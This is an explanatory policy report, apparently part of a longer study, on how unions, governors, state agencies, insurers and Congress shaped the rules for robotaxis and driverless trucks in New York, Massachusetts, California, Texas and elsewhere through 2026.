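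Washington, D.C., is trying to settle the same conflict with a compromise. In November 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, published a revised bill that would allow paid robotaxis and also give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. According to Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, each company could deploy up to 200 cars, with up to 800 in the whole city, and raising the cap would take another law. For three years, a quarter of the fee revenue left after costs would go to retraining displaced drivers. Even if the council passed the bill in 2026, Rogers expects no paid service before 2028.

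### Drivers who had just won a union

Ride-hailing drivers have always been hard to organise because they work alone, many of them for a short time, and federal law does not give independent contractors the right to bargain collectively. Some states have now created that right. Massachusetts voters approved it in 2024, and the state's drivers voted to form their union in May 2026 (Adame, 2026, *'This affects our income'*). Illinois passed a similar law that spring. A union solves part of the problem Olson described, because it has staff, money and a list of members even when each driver has little reason to act alone. It also has its own stake in whether robotaxis replace drivers, because it cannot survive without them.

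The Boston campaign started earlier. In July 2025 the App Drivers Union and Local 25 of the Teamsters, a union mainly of truck and delivery drivers, rallied outside city hall before a four-hour council hearing. City councillors joined them. The mayor's officials raised different concerns, including traffic, emissions and access for disabled people. GBH reported that Boston's head of streets told the hearing Waymo had not shown it could operate in a place like Boston. More than 40% of the state's 91 million ride-hailing trips in a year begin in the city. A disability adviser who spoke in favour of the cars said he had turned down jobs because he could not get to them.

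Councillors then proposed an ordinance that would keep driverless cars out until the city had studied their effect on ride-hailing drivers' employment and set up permits. Insurance Journal pointed out that even then the cars could not operate without a human safety operator inside. That requirement would remain whatever the study found about jobs or crashes. The Teamsters described the ordinance mainly as a way to study the cars and set up an advisory board, though their statement also included a paramedic's plea to keep trained people at the wheel. Waymo's spokesman called it a ban "based entirely on vibes".

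Besides trying to enter Massachusetts through Boston, Waymo wanted a state law. In the spring of 2026 Governor Maura Healey's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, proposed legalising driverless ride-hailing in a large economic development bill. He put the idea to labour leaders in April and May, and they rejected it. They feared that ride-hailing jobs would be lost and that driverless trucks and buses would follow, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026). The bill went forward without the provision, and neither the House nor the Senate added it.

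The public learned of this only when the *Boston Globe* reported it on 30 November 2026. In *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, Wilkins (2026) gives most of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers in the state. Those drivers had not finished forming their union when the meetings took place, so a promise of votes probably mattered more than any record of delivering them. But the Teamsters and other established unions had been campaigning for almost a year by then, and the administration might have listened to them even without the App Drivers Union. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer and transport consultant, told the *Globe* that unions are a substantial voting bloc, which an official would want to be aware of.

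Healey, like Hochul, was seeking re-election in 2026, and both governors sided with drivers. By contrast, the mayors most likely to ban Uber had secure seats. Both patterns make sense if politicians facing an election listen to whoever is likely to vote on the issue. Uber had local riders by the time councils voted, while New York and Massachusetts had tens of thousands of organised drivers and no riders who would miss a robotaxi service.

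Illinois has the same combination. Representative Kam Buckner's bill, HB 4663, would create a pilot with a limited number of cars to collect data for the state. In mid-November 2026 it was still in the House Rules Committee, where the leadership can hold a bill without a vote. Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, expected Chicagoans to rely on human drivers for the near future. Waymo employees have been driving its cars around the city since February to map the streets. The service workers' union SEIU, which helped to win the drivers' right to unionise, opposes robotaxis and estimates that each one replaces about four jobs, a figure that may be high because of that opposition. At that rate, 2,000 robotaxis in New York City would replace about 8,000 of its more than 100,000 for-hire drivers.

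Minnesota has no law on driverless cars, so opponents in Minneapolis have no existing restriction to defend. Waymo began testing there in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars and a driver in each. Four councillors, nearly a third of the council, proposed that every self-driving car carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", who would have immediate access to the brakes and steering and earn at least the minimum wage. Their reasons included safety, traffic and gig workers' jobs. Waymo called the proposal a de facto ban. The mayor, Jacob Frey, did not endorse it and said he would follow the state, and the council scheduled a public hearing for 22 September 2026. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) says no other American city had proposed such a rule, but Boston's ordinance came first.

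Unions are the largest part of the opposition nationally too. Reason's opinion article *The people fighting technology that could save thousands of lives* (2026) cites an estimate by Brian Chau, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for the Future. He found that unions made up 78% of the organisations opposing driverless vehicles and accounted for close to 70% of opponents' spending. Chau concedes that his measures are imperfect, and the number of organisations is weak evidence of which ones changed politicians' minds.

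### San Francisco

California decided who would regulate driverless cars before much was at stake. A 2012 law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for them, including those with nobody at the wheel. Carrying passengers for money also requires approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which already regulated Uber and Lyft. San Francisco regulates its taxis, but robotaxis are not taxis under California law, so the city could not block them by withholding a permit.

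On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, then a General Motors company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport and fire officials had objected that stalled cars blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews, and taxi drivers spoke against the companies at the commission's hearing. The commissioners could consider the city's objections and still approve the service, whereas similar objections from a city government in New York would have been enough to stop it there. California's governor appoints the commissioners, so they don't answer to San Francisco's voters.

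Opponents then tried to give cities power over robotaxis through Senate Bill 915 in 2024. The Teamsters and three Los Angeles City Council members supported the bill and appeared together at a news conference. Lindsay Dougherty, a Teamsters vice president, said there that the bill would do what state agencies had failed to do, according to MyNewsLA. The bill failed in the Assembly. The union has put more of its effort in California into driverless trucks than into robotaxis.

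The California agencies have not approved everything the industry wanted. In October 2023, ten weeks after the commission's vote, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits following a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. As of July 2025, 30 companies could test in the state but only Waymo could carry paying passengers (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police, public transit*, 2025). A company in California has to satisfy specialists about its cars, while in New York it first has to persuade the governor and a majority of legislators to allow such cars at all. Drivers have far more influence over that decision.

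### Arizona and Texas

Arizona and Texas went further than California and allowed driverless cars unless someone found a reason to stop them. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, invited testing by executive order in 2015, and in 2018 he allowed cars with nobody inside provided they could obey traffic law. Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area to the public in 2020. The Texas legislature legalised driverless cars in 2017 and barred cities from regulating them, the same year it overrode Austin on Uber and Lyft. Texas has since required driverless operators to get a state permit, but Austin still cannot block them.

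When Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, the company could put its human safety operators in the passenger seat, but in San Francisco they had to sit behind the wheel.

Where robotaxis are already legal, opponents have to pass a law to stop them, while opponents in New York only had to keep one from passing. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo started service in June 2025. The drivers' union there reports lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since then, and in August 2026 it asked the city council for help, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). These are drivers' own reports, and other things may have changed too. But even a union that can show real losses would have to get the city or state to remove a service that passengers already use.

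The same is true in Philadelphia, where the city government sympathizes with Waymo's opponents. About 100 people rallied outside city hall in May 2026 before a council hearing on the company, and council members, clergy and unions asked the state transportation department to halt Waymo (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They had to ask the state because the city could do little itself, which officials criticized in WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city's lack of power over driverless cars* (2026). New York and Philadelphia are both old, dense cities with strong unions and an angry coalition, and much of the difference between them comes from each state's earlier decision.

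### Other explanations

The law already kept driverless cars out of New York, so the companies had to ask for a change. Arizona and Texas also once had no law on driverless cars, and their politicians wrote one. Hochul and Healey's administration both favoured the cars and tried to do the same in 2026, but opposition led them to give up without a vote. The opponents may have been only part of the reason, since officials rarely say everything about why they dropped a proposal. The three unsuccessful versions of S344 might have failed even without a coalition against them, because most bills do.

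Some states may have passed permissive laws because their unions were weak. Arizona and Texas have few union members, while New York, Massachusetts and Illinois have many. California also has strong unions, but it allows robotaxis because its legislature handed the question to state agencies in 2012, when the cars were a distant prospect and ride-hailing drivers hardly existed. If California had left the decision until 2026, the Teamsters and a drivers' union might well have blocked robotaxis.

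Crashes do not explain the pattern well. Arizona kept its permissive policy after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, and California suspended Cruise without stopping Waymo. New York's opposition did not depend on mistaken safety figures either. In July 2026 a research group at Hunter College led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. The group retracted the study after Waymo pointed out errors, and the corrected version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes. The correction did not address Desai's objection, which was about jobs. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) quotes her calling the cars a threat to "the idea of this job at all". Hochul had dropped her plan five months before the study appeared.

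Snow is a better safety explanation. New York, Boston, Chicago and Minneapolis have hard winters, while Phoenix, Austin and San Francisco do not. At the 2025 Boston hearing, a Waymo manager admitted that the company had not yet vetted its technology for snow. That gave officials in cold cities a good reason to keep the cars off the road in bad weather, or until they had passed a winter test, but not to require an operator on a dry day in July, as Boston's ordinance would. Hochul's office did not mention weather when it withdrew the plan.

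New Yorkers also worry about traffic. A second study from Schwartz's group, written with the campaign group Open Plans, found that Waymo's cars in California travel 0.71 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, against 0.49 for Uber and Lyft cars in New York. A robotaxi therefore drives about 15% farther than an Uber for each passenger mile (1.71 miles against 1.49). If 2,000 robotaxis came to the city and replaced no existing trips, they would add nearly 294,000 vehicle miles a day. *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (Kuntzman, 2026) reports these figures along with Waymo's reply that its empty mileage is falling. The extra traffic is a reasonable ground for a cap or a mileage fee in Manhattan, but it cannot explain the end of a plan that applied only to the rest of the state.

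Public opinion might explain more, though it is hard to say whether it shaped the rules or was shaped by them. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 71% of Americans would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026) cites a 2025 poll by the political group GrowSF suggesting that two-thirds of San Francisco residents supported autonomous vehicles. The state had let the cars in over the city government's objections, and residents had two years to get used to them before the poll. Although San Franciscans may have been keener on technology to begin with, their support is at least partly a result of the permission, which would explain why Waymo was so eager to start in Buffalo or Rochester and why Desai did not want it to.

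*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes a city that had begun to turn against the robotaxis it once embraced. That change has not given San Francisco any more power over them. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of battery in heavy traffic and had to be towed (KQED, *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie responded by backing a bill in Congress on how the cars deal with emergency crews. Lurie has to seek such rules from Washington, whereas Mamdani can keep robotaxis off New York's streets by leaving an expired permit unrenewed.

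## How has the Teamsters union fared against driverless trucks?

In 2023 and 2024, the Teamsters union persuaded nearly every member of the California legislature to vote to require a human driver in every heavy self-driving truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, and in April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles opened the way for trucks with nobody inside. The union is now suing the department and says the next governor has promised to reverse the decision. There was little fight in Texas and Arizona, because driverless trucks were carrying freight on the highways before anyone had organised much opposition.

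### The ban and the human-operator bills

When California began to allow driverless testing in 2018, its rules excluded any vehicle over 10,000 pounds. A large delivery van can weigh that much, and a loaded semi-truck weighs up to 80,000 pounds. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024) attributes the limit to safety, since heavier vehicles do more damage in a collision, while Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) attributes it largely to unions' fears for jobs. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had written the ban itself, under the 2012 law that put it in charge of driverless vehicles, so it could lift the ban without asking legislators.

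California's DMV took the first step toward rules for heavy driverless trucks in January 2023, when it held a public workshop after years of lobbying. The same month, Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316, a bill to require a human safety driver in those trucks for at least five years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023), the Teamsters sponsored the bill and highway safety groups backed it, while driverless-vehicle companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* gives the votes as 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate.

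Newsom vetoed AB 316 on 22 September 2023. In *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), he called the bill unnecessary because the department already had the power to regulate heavy trucks and to suspend permits. He expected draft rules "in the coming months" and told the state's labour agency to lead talks on how to limit job losses. Land Line, the magazine of the independent truckers' association, noted that the draft came out the following summer.

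By then Aguiar-Curry had a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, before the legislature. The operator would have needed whatever licence the truck required, which for a semi is a commercial one. By 2030, or five years after testing began, the department would have reported on the trucks' safety and their effect on jobs, and recommended whether to keep the operator. Even if the report was favourable, a company could not have removed the operator until another year after a legislative hearing, and then only with the express approval of both the legislature and the governor. Legislators who cared mainly about jobs could therefore have kept the operator in the cab by doing nothing, even if the trucks rarely crashed.

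The safety case for the bill was mixed. The committee's staff cited federal figures showing that in 63% of fatal crashes involving a large truck, the critical event was another vehicle, person, animal or object in the truck's lane or moving into it. Investigators recorded a driver-related factor for 32% of the truck drivers, compared with 55% of the drivers of passenger vehicles. Replacing truck drivers would therefore not remove the cause of many fatal crashes, though a machine that brakes sooner might avoid some of them. The staff also noted that truck drivers carry fire extinguishers and can help at a roadside fire. The League of California Cities supported the bill because of San Francisco's experience with robotaxis, including 92 incidents that the city reported over seven months.

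The legislature passed AB 2286 almost unanimously, according to FleetOwner, but Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2024. The same day, he vetoed a bill that would have made companies report more about their vehicles' failures. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that 35 jurisdictions already allowed testing of heavy driverless trucks and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them. He rejected the choice between workers and technology as a "false binary" and said that his office had offered several rounds of amendments without success.

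The Teamsters and the state labour federation then tried a different bill. AB 33 would have barred driverless vehicles of any size from delivering goods directly to homes or businesses, with a fine of up to $25,000 per violation. It would have let driverless trucks run between freight depots if the department ever allowed them, a concession the union had not made in the two earlier bills. The bill still suited the union's membership, because many Teamsters make local deliveries for UPS and food distributors, while most long-haul drivers do not belong to a union.

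But AB 33 would also have outlawed a type of driverless delivery that already existed. Nuro had held a permit since December 2020 for small delivery vehicles with no place for a human operator, and had worked with Kroger and Domino's. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025) asked whether it made sense to ban driverless grocery delivery while allowing driverless cars to carry people. AB 33 had not become law by August 2026, when the union was still citing a poll that showed support for such legislation.

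### Why the majorities were not enough

California's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. AB 316 had passed with 69 and 36, so the same members could have made it law over Newsom's veto. But most of the members belonged to Newsom's party and needed his signature on other bills, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor since 1979.

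Some legislators may also have supported the bills because they expected a veto, which would let them please the union without having to answer for the law's consequences. One of Newsom's top business officials had opposed AB 316 in public, and StateScoop reported that the veto came as no surprise. The record doesn't show how many of the 69 would have voted yes if their votes had settled the matter.

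Newsom had less reason to fear the union than the governors of New York and Massachusetts, who were seeking re-election when they gave up on driverless cars. He had won his second and last term as governor in 2022. But he had also been friendly to the driverless-vehicle industry for years, so he might have vetoed the bills even with an election ahead.

Who had the power to lift the ban on driverless trucks mattered at least as much as Newsom's own position. New York and California both had a ban that the unions liked. In New York only the legislature could remove it, and the unions won without a vote. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles could remove it, so the union had to get a new law passed to keep the ban, and that required the support of the governor, who also controlled the department. The Assembly committee's staff described the choice in AB 2286 as whether to trust the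 department to decide when trucks no longer needed a driver or to give the legislature a say.

Trucks also cross state lines, which makes a holdout state easier to isolate. A robotaxi company that can't operate in New York City loses those passengers, but a truck developer can refine its system in Texas while it waits for other states to open. *California Autonomous Truck Ban Vetoed by Governor* (Lockridge, 2024) lists Waabi, Kodiak, Aurora, Volvo's driverless-truck division and Bot Auto among the companies working in Texas. California's ban didn't stop the technology, and Newsom could point to business going elsewhere.

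### The rules of April 2026

The department published its first draft in August 2024, revised it twice after public comment and adopted final rules on 28 April 2026. The rules let companies apply for permits for self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds and, eventually, run them with nobody inside. Self-driving trucks carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household goods being moved remain banned.

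A company must get its permits in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, then another 500,000 without one, before a heavy truck can go into commercial service. Only 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Ten trucks each covering 2,000 miles a week would finish each stage in 25 weeks, so the process could take about a year. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and how the company operates it are safe.

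The union ended up with less than it might have had on road access and remote supervision. The 2024 draft, which Newsom cited in his second veto, would have limited heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more. The final rules only keep them off local roads with limits of 25 or less, except on a direct route to a depot or warehouse. The department also told the committee that people who supervise vehicles remotely can use a foreign driving licence, so a company could move that work abroad. However, anyone who drives a heavy truck remotely must keep to the same limits on working hours as a driver in the cab.

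Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026) reported that both co-chairs of Teamsters California said the legislature should decide so large a change and that the department had made policy "behind closed doors". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the department's workshop, public hearing and several rounds of written comments. The union had a stronger case in objecting that the department had not seriously estimated the effect on jobs.

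### The lawsuit

On 5 August 2026 the union petitioned Alameda County Superior Court to repeal the rules. California requires a detailed economic study, called a standardized regulatory impact assessment, for any regulation whose effects exceed $50 million in a year. The department estimated the cost of its rules at $5.8 million and skipped the study. The union puts the first-year direct cost at almost $288 million, or $576 million with indirect effects (Riquelmy, *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*). It also claims that the department failed to consider the danger to other motorists (Teamsters California, 2026).

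The two estimates differ so much because the union's includes what truck companies would spend to enter the state, on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. To show that the department broke the law, the union has to argue that driverless trucks would bring a great deal of investment and some new jobs to California. It also fears that more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers would lose their jobs, but that would happen later. A company has to start with a safety driver in each truck and finish both stages of testing before it can go into commercial service, so few drivers are likely to lose work in the first year. The department's statement that the rules were unlikely to eliminate jobs may be nearly true for that year but badly wrong over the following ten.

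Critics of the suit have focused on the remedy. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion article from a think tank that favours lighter regulation, concedes that the complaint about the missing study may have merit, but objects that the union wants the old ban back rather than the study. That objection is only partly right, because Riquelmy reports that the union also asked the judge to declare the rules "major", which would oblige the department to do the study. The article also recalls that the early Teamsters, who drove horses, took in the drivers of motor vehicles and helped to write the rules for them. But motor trucks still needed drivers, so the union could recruit the people who replaced its members.

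A victory in court might only delay the rules. The study would inform the department but not bind it, so the department could adopt the same rules again once the study was finished. The suit also did not stop the first permits, which Aurora and Kodiak received within two weeks. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Kodiak was soon testing a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View. For now, a safety driver has to stay behind the wheel.

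Delay is unusually useful to the union, however, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the case as a problem for the next governor, who would have to balance labour's concerns against a priority of the technology industry. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, won that election in November. In March, after pressure from organised labour, he had posted that "Trucks still need drivers", and the union says he committed to reversing the heavy-truck rules. That commitment would be unusual, since LAist's *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor* (2026) reports that he made few policy commitments in the campaign. The union lost under Newsom because the governor controls the department, and that control could now work in its favour.

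Becerra can't cancel the rules on his first day, because the department would have to go through another rulemaking, and its last one took 20 months from the first draft. California's definition of a major regulation also covers repeals, so if the union is right about the money at stake, the department might have to do the economic study before restoring the ban. Becerra will also face budget trouble, according to CBS News' *Becerra prepares to take office as California governor, with budget challenges looming* (2026), and may not want to turn investment away.

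### Drivers, carriers, shippers and developers

The union argues on behalf of many more drivers than it represents. Its California branch has over 250,000 members in several industries, and only some of them drive semi-trucks. Its case in the lawsuit is based on the 200,000 employed drivers and, according to Engadget, a similar number who are self-employed.

Independent owner-operators drive their own trucks, so automation threatens both their income and the value of their trucks. They have no employer to bargain with or strike against. They could in principle buy driverless trucks and live off the earnings, as some medallion owners live off a lease, but they couldn't spread the cost of depots, maintenance and remote supervision over hundreds of trucks as a large fleet can. Their association follows the issue closely in its magazine, but the Teamsters sponsored the bills and brought the suit.

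Large carriers are on the other side. Chris Spear, president of the American Trucking Associations, welcomed the 2023 veto and has told Congress that driverless trucks will not displace drivers, according to *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill* in Transport Topics, which the association publishes. That would be true if the trucks only filled jobs that carriers can't fill, but carriers also have a reason to replace drivers, who are one of the largest costs of moving freight. Some smaller firms also favor the trucks. The owner of a trucking company at the Port of Oakland told ABC7, for *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, that driverless trucks would make it easier to find and keep drivers and to prevent accidents.

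Shippers, the businesses whose goods the trucks carry, have been less prominent, though the California Grocers Association opposed AB 33. Like Uber's riders, they gain from a cheaper service, but they already have associations and lobbyists and don't need an app to organise them. Many developers opposed AB 33, and Aurora, PlusAI and Bot Auto welcomed the 2026 rules, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. This fits Stigler's point that employers can organise against licensing, and in California their customers and the developers joined them.

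The public was closer to the union's side. Teamsters California cites a poll in which four in five voters supported a law requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. A 2026 national poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which the Assembly committee quotes, found 85% of Americans concerned about driverless trucks. But 61% of respondents to the same poll said that requiring companies to meet minimum government safety standards would address their concerns about driverless vehicles. Many people who support requiring a human operator might therefore accept safety standards instead.

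### Texas and Arizona

Union members make up less than 5% of workers in Texas and Arizona, compared with roughly 15% in California. Texas and Arizona had also legalised driverless vehicles, without a weight limit like California's, before the trucks were ready. In December 2021, TuSimple drove a truck with nobody inside about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix, in Arizona. Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 and later showed that its trucks could cover a 1,000-mile route.

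Within weeks of its Texas launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which built the trucks and was concerned about prototype parts in them. PACCAR, which had its own reputation to protect, thus got for a while what the Teamsters had failed to get through two California bills. It could also drop the requirement without a hearing or a vote whenever it was satisfied with the parts.

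These states have both weak unions and permissive laws, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Long, dry highways and heavy freight traffic would have drawn the companies to Texas anyway. But California had much of that too, and Kodiak, whose office is in Mountain View, still did its driverless work elsewhere until 2026.

### Warning triangles

Even in Texas, a federal rule stood in the way of trucks with nobody inside. When a truck breaks down and stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck, and a driverless truck has nobody to place them. Officials wrote the rule long before anybody expected driverless trucks, and they didn't intend it to protect jobs.

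A company could send somebody else, but that would be so expensive that it would have little reason to replace its drivers. A crew traveling at 60 miles per hour could reach only trucks within 10 miles in the time allowed, so the company would need a crew every 20 miles, or 12 crews waiting along the 230 miles from Houston to Dallas.

In January 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking programme, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the agency that regulates trucking, for a five-year exemption from the rule requiring warning triangles when a truck stops on the roadside. They wanted to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. A beacon starts working at once, and no one has to walk along the shoulder to place it. But a triangle 200 feet behind the truck can warn drivers before they come round a bend, and at 65 miles per hour that distance gives them about two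 more seconds.

The law allows an exemption only if it is likely to be at least as safe as the rule. In December 2024 the agency found that the companies had not shown this and refused, and Aurora went to a federal appeals court. In October 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency gave Aurora a waiver to use the beacons. A waiver lasts three months at most, so a company that relies on one has to keep reapplying. A firm planning to buy hundreds of trucks would want something more permanent, and the industry has turned to Congress to get it.

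### The BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act is a five-year, $580 billion bill to fund roads, bridges and transit, with a part on driverless trucks. It would allow, but not require, cab-mounted beacons as warning devices. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, report a vote of 62 to 2 on 22 May 2026. Despite the title, the vote was in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, not the full House. In mid-June the bill was still waiting for a House floor vote, and the Senate's commerce committee was reportedly working on its own legislation. The wider SELF DRIVE Act, which covers cars, was stuck in another House committee. The lopsided vote is weak evidence of support for driverless trucks, since few members want to oppose a bill that pays for roads in their districts.

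The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national standard requiring manufacturers to show, with a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. Unlike AB 2286, it would set a condition that a company could meet with evidence.

Labour would get much less than a driver in every cab. A human operator would have to ride in trucks carrying hazardous materials that need warning placards and in vehicles that mainly carry children. Remote drivers and supervisors would need the proper commercial qualifications, and their monitoring time would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. They would also have to work in the United States, whereas California's rules let remote supervisors work abroad. Unions would sit with industry, police and insurers on a committee that advises on matters such as how many trucks one person may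 supervise. The number of jobs left will depend on that limit. With 200,000 trucks on the road at once, a limit of 20 trucks per person would require 10,000 people, and a limit of five would require 40,000.

The bill's preemption provision matters most to the fight in California. Federal law already limits state rules on truck safety, and the bill would make clear that those limits apply to driverless trucks in interstate commerce. Under existing law, a state can enforce a stricter rule than the federal one unless the transportation secretary finds that it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal rules or puts an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. California would therefore have to defend a law requiring a driver on safety grounds, and saving drivers' jobs would not count. If the bill passed, Becerra could keep his promise to the Teamsters and the transportation secretary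 could still overrule him.

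## What did insurers and trial lawyers want from the rules?

Insurers and trial lawyers also resisted federal preemption, but neither group was trying to keep a person at the wheel. Insurers wanted states to keep regulating insurance and deciding who pays after a crash, and they wanted the data that driverless cars record. Trial lawyers, who represent injured people and usually take a share of what their clients win, wanted a company they could sue in open court. Both groups could do well with driverless cars on those terms, so they tried to amend bills that drivers' unions wanted to defeat.

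### What driverless cars change for insurers

In most American states, the insurer of the driver who caused a crash pays for the damage. When software is driving, nobody in the car has been careless, so an injured person may have to prove that the product was defective, which takes expert witnesses and the developer's records. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group, warned state legislators in July 2026 that uncertainty about liability could make it harder for victims to get compensation. APCIA's *Insuring Autonomy* (2026) describes the change for its members as a move from assessing drivers to assessing systems.

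If household policies are replaced by a few large contracts, the smaller members of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) are probably the most exposed. Its 1,300 members write 53% of the country's car insurance, and many are local or regional companies that would struggle to win a contract for a national fleet. APCIA has proposed a separate insurance requirement for manufacturers whenever a fully automated system is driving. That would protect crash victims and give insurers something to sell in place of the lost household policies.

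An insurer can set a human driver's premium using age, past crashes and claims. To price a driving system, it needs to know which system a car has and how often cars with that system crash. After a collision, it needs to know whether the system was on and what it did. The developer holds most of this information. If a robotaxi hits an insurer's customer, the insurer may have only the customer's memory to compare with the developer's recordings.

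APCIA opposes both blanket immunity for manufacturers and strict liability, under which an owner or manufacturer would have to pay even if no one proved fault. Its stated reason is that state law can adapt if everyone involved has reasonable access to the data. Immunity would leave other people's insurers paying for software errors. Strict liability for manufacturers would help victims, but would move the risk, and the business of insuring it, to a few large companies.

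### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, while states license drivers, write traffic laws and regulate insurance. Driverless cars blur this division because the manufacturer also supplies the driver. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a new division in a draft bill, which a House subcommittee considered on 13 January 2026. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case for its driving system and show it to the Department of Transportation on request. In return, no state or city could prohibit the system "in whole or in part" from entering the market, and no state could require manufacturers to report serious crashes to it.

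APCIA opposed the draft "as currently written", according to Insurance Journal, while NAMIC hoped to work with the sponsors. In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), NAMIC objected to the "vague and broad nature" of the preemption, which it thought could reach registration, licensing, operation and even insurance requirements. It also thought the safety case looked less demanding than the voluntary assessments regulators already invited. Latta told the hearing he did not mean to upset state law on matters such as traffic, franchising, titling and licensing. NAMIC reported this assurance to a Senate committee on 4 February, in a second *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), but still asked for narrower wording.

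The next day Latta introduced a revised *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which listed the state powers it would leave alone: traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection and environmental law.

Insurers can claim some credit for the protection of insurance, since they had asked for it three weeks earlier and had the most obvious stake in it. But consumer groups had complained in January about nearly everything on the list, including insurance. Another new clause protected state laws on how dealers sell and repair these vehicles, which matters far more to car dealers than to insurers. NAMIC had also asked that states keep their authority over licensing and operation, but the list includes neither.

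Latta also dropped a bracketed sentence from the January draft that would have made the software the legal driver whenever it was on. The deletion suited NAMIC, which had pointed out that state traffic and insurance codes assume a person is driving, but this is weak evidence that insurers caused it.

The exception for traffic laws may matter more to drivers than to insurers. New York's rule requiring a hand on the wheel is a traffic law, so the state could argue that the bill leaves it in force. A robotaxi company would reply that a rule keeping its cars off the road prohibits them "in part". Insurers did not oppose driverless cars, but by defending state powers they may have helped preserve one that drivers use to keep the cars out.

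On 10 February the subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed. Dingell withdrew as a sponsor and voted no, although she said she still expected a bipartisan law. NAMIC (2026) welcomed the revised text the same day as "an important step forward". NAMIC represents more than half the car insurance market and had got most of what it wanted on preemption by then, so insurers' objections cannot explain the vote.

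Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributes the opposition to remaining concerns about preemption and to some members' view that the reporting requirements were too weak. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) mentions union resistance. Safety groups and the National Governors Association had also objected, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, and in January a Waymo car had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The vote does not show how much each of these mattered.

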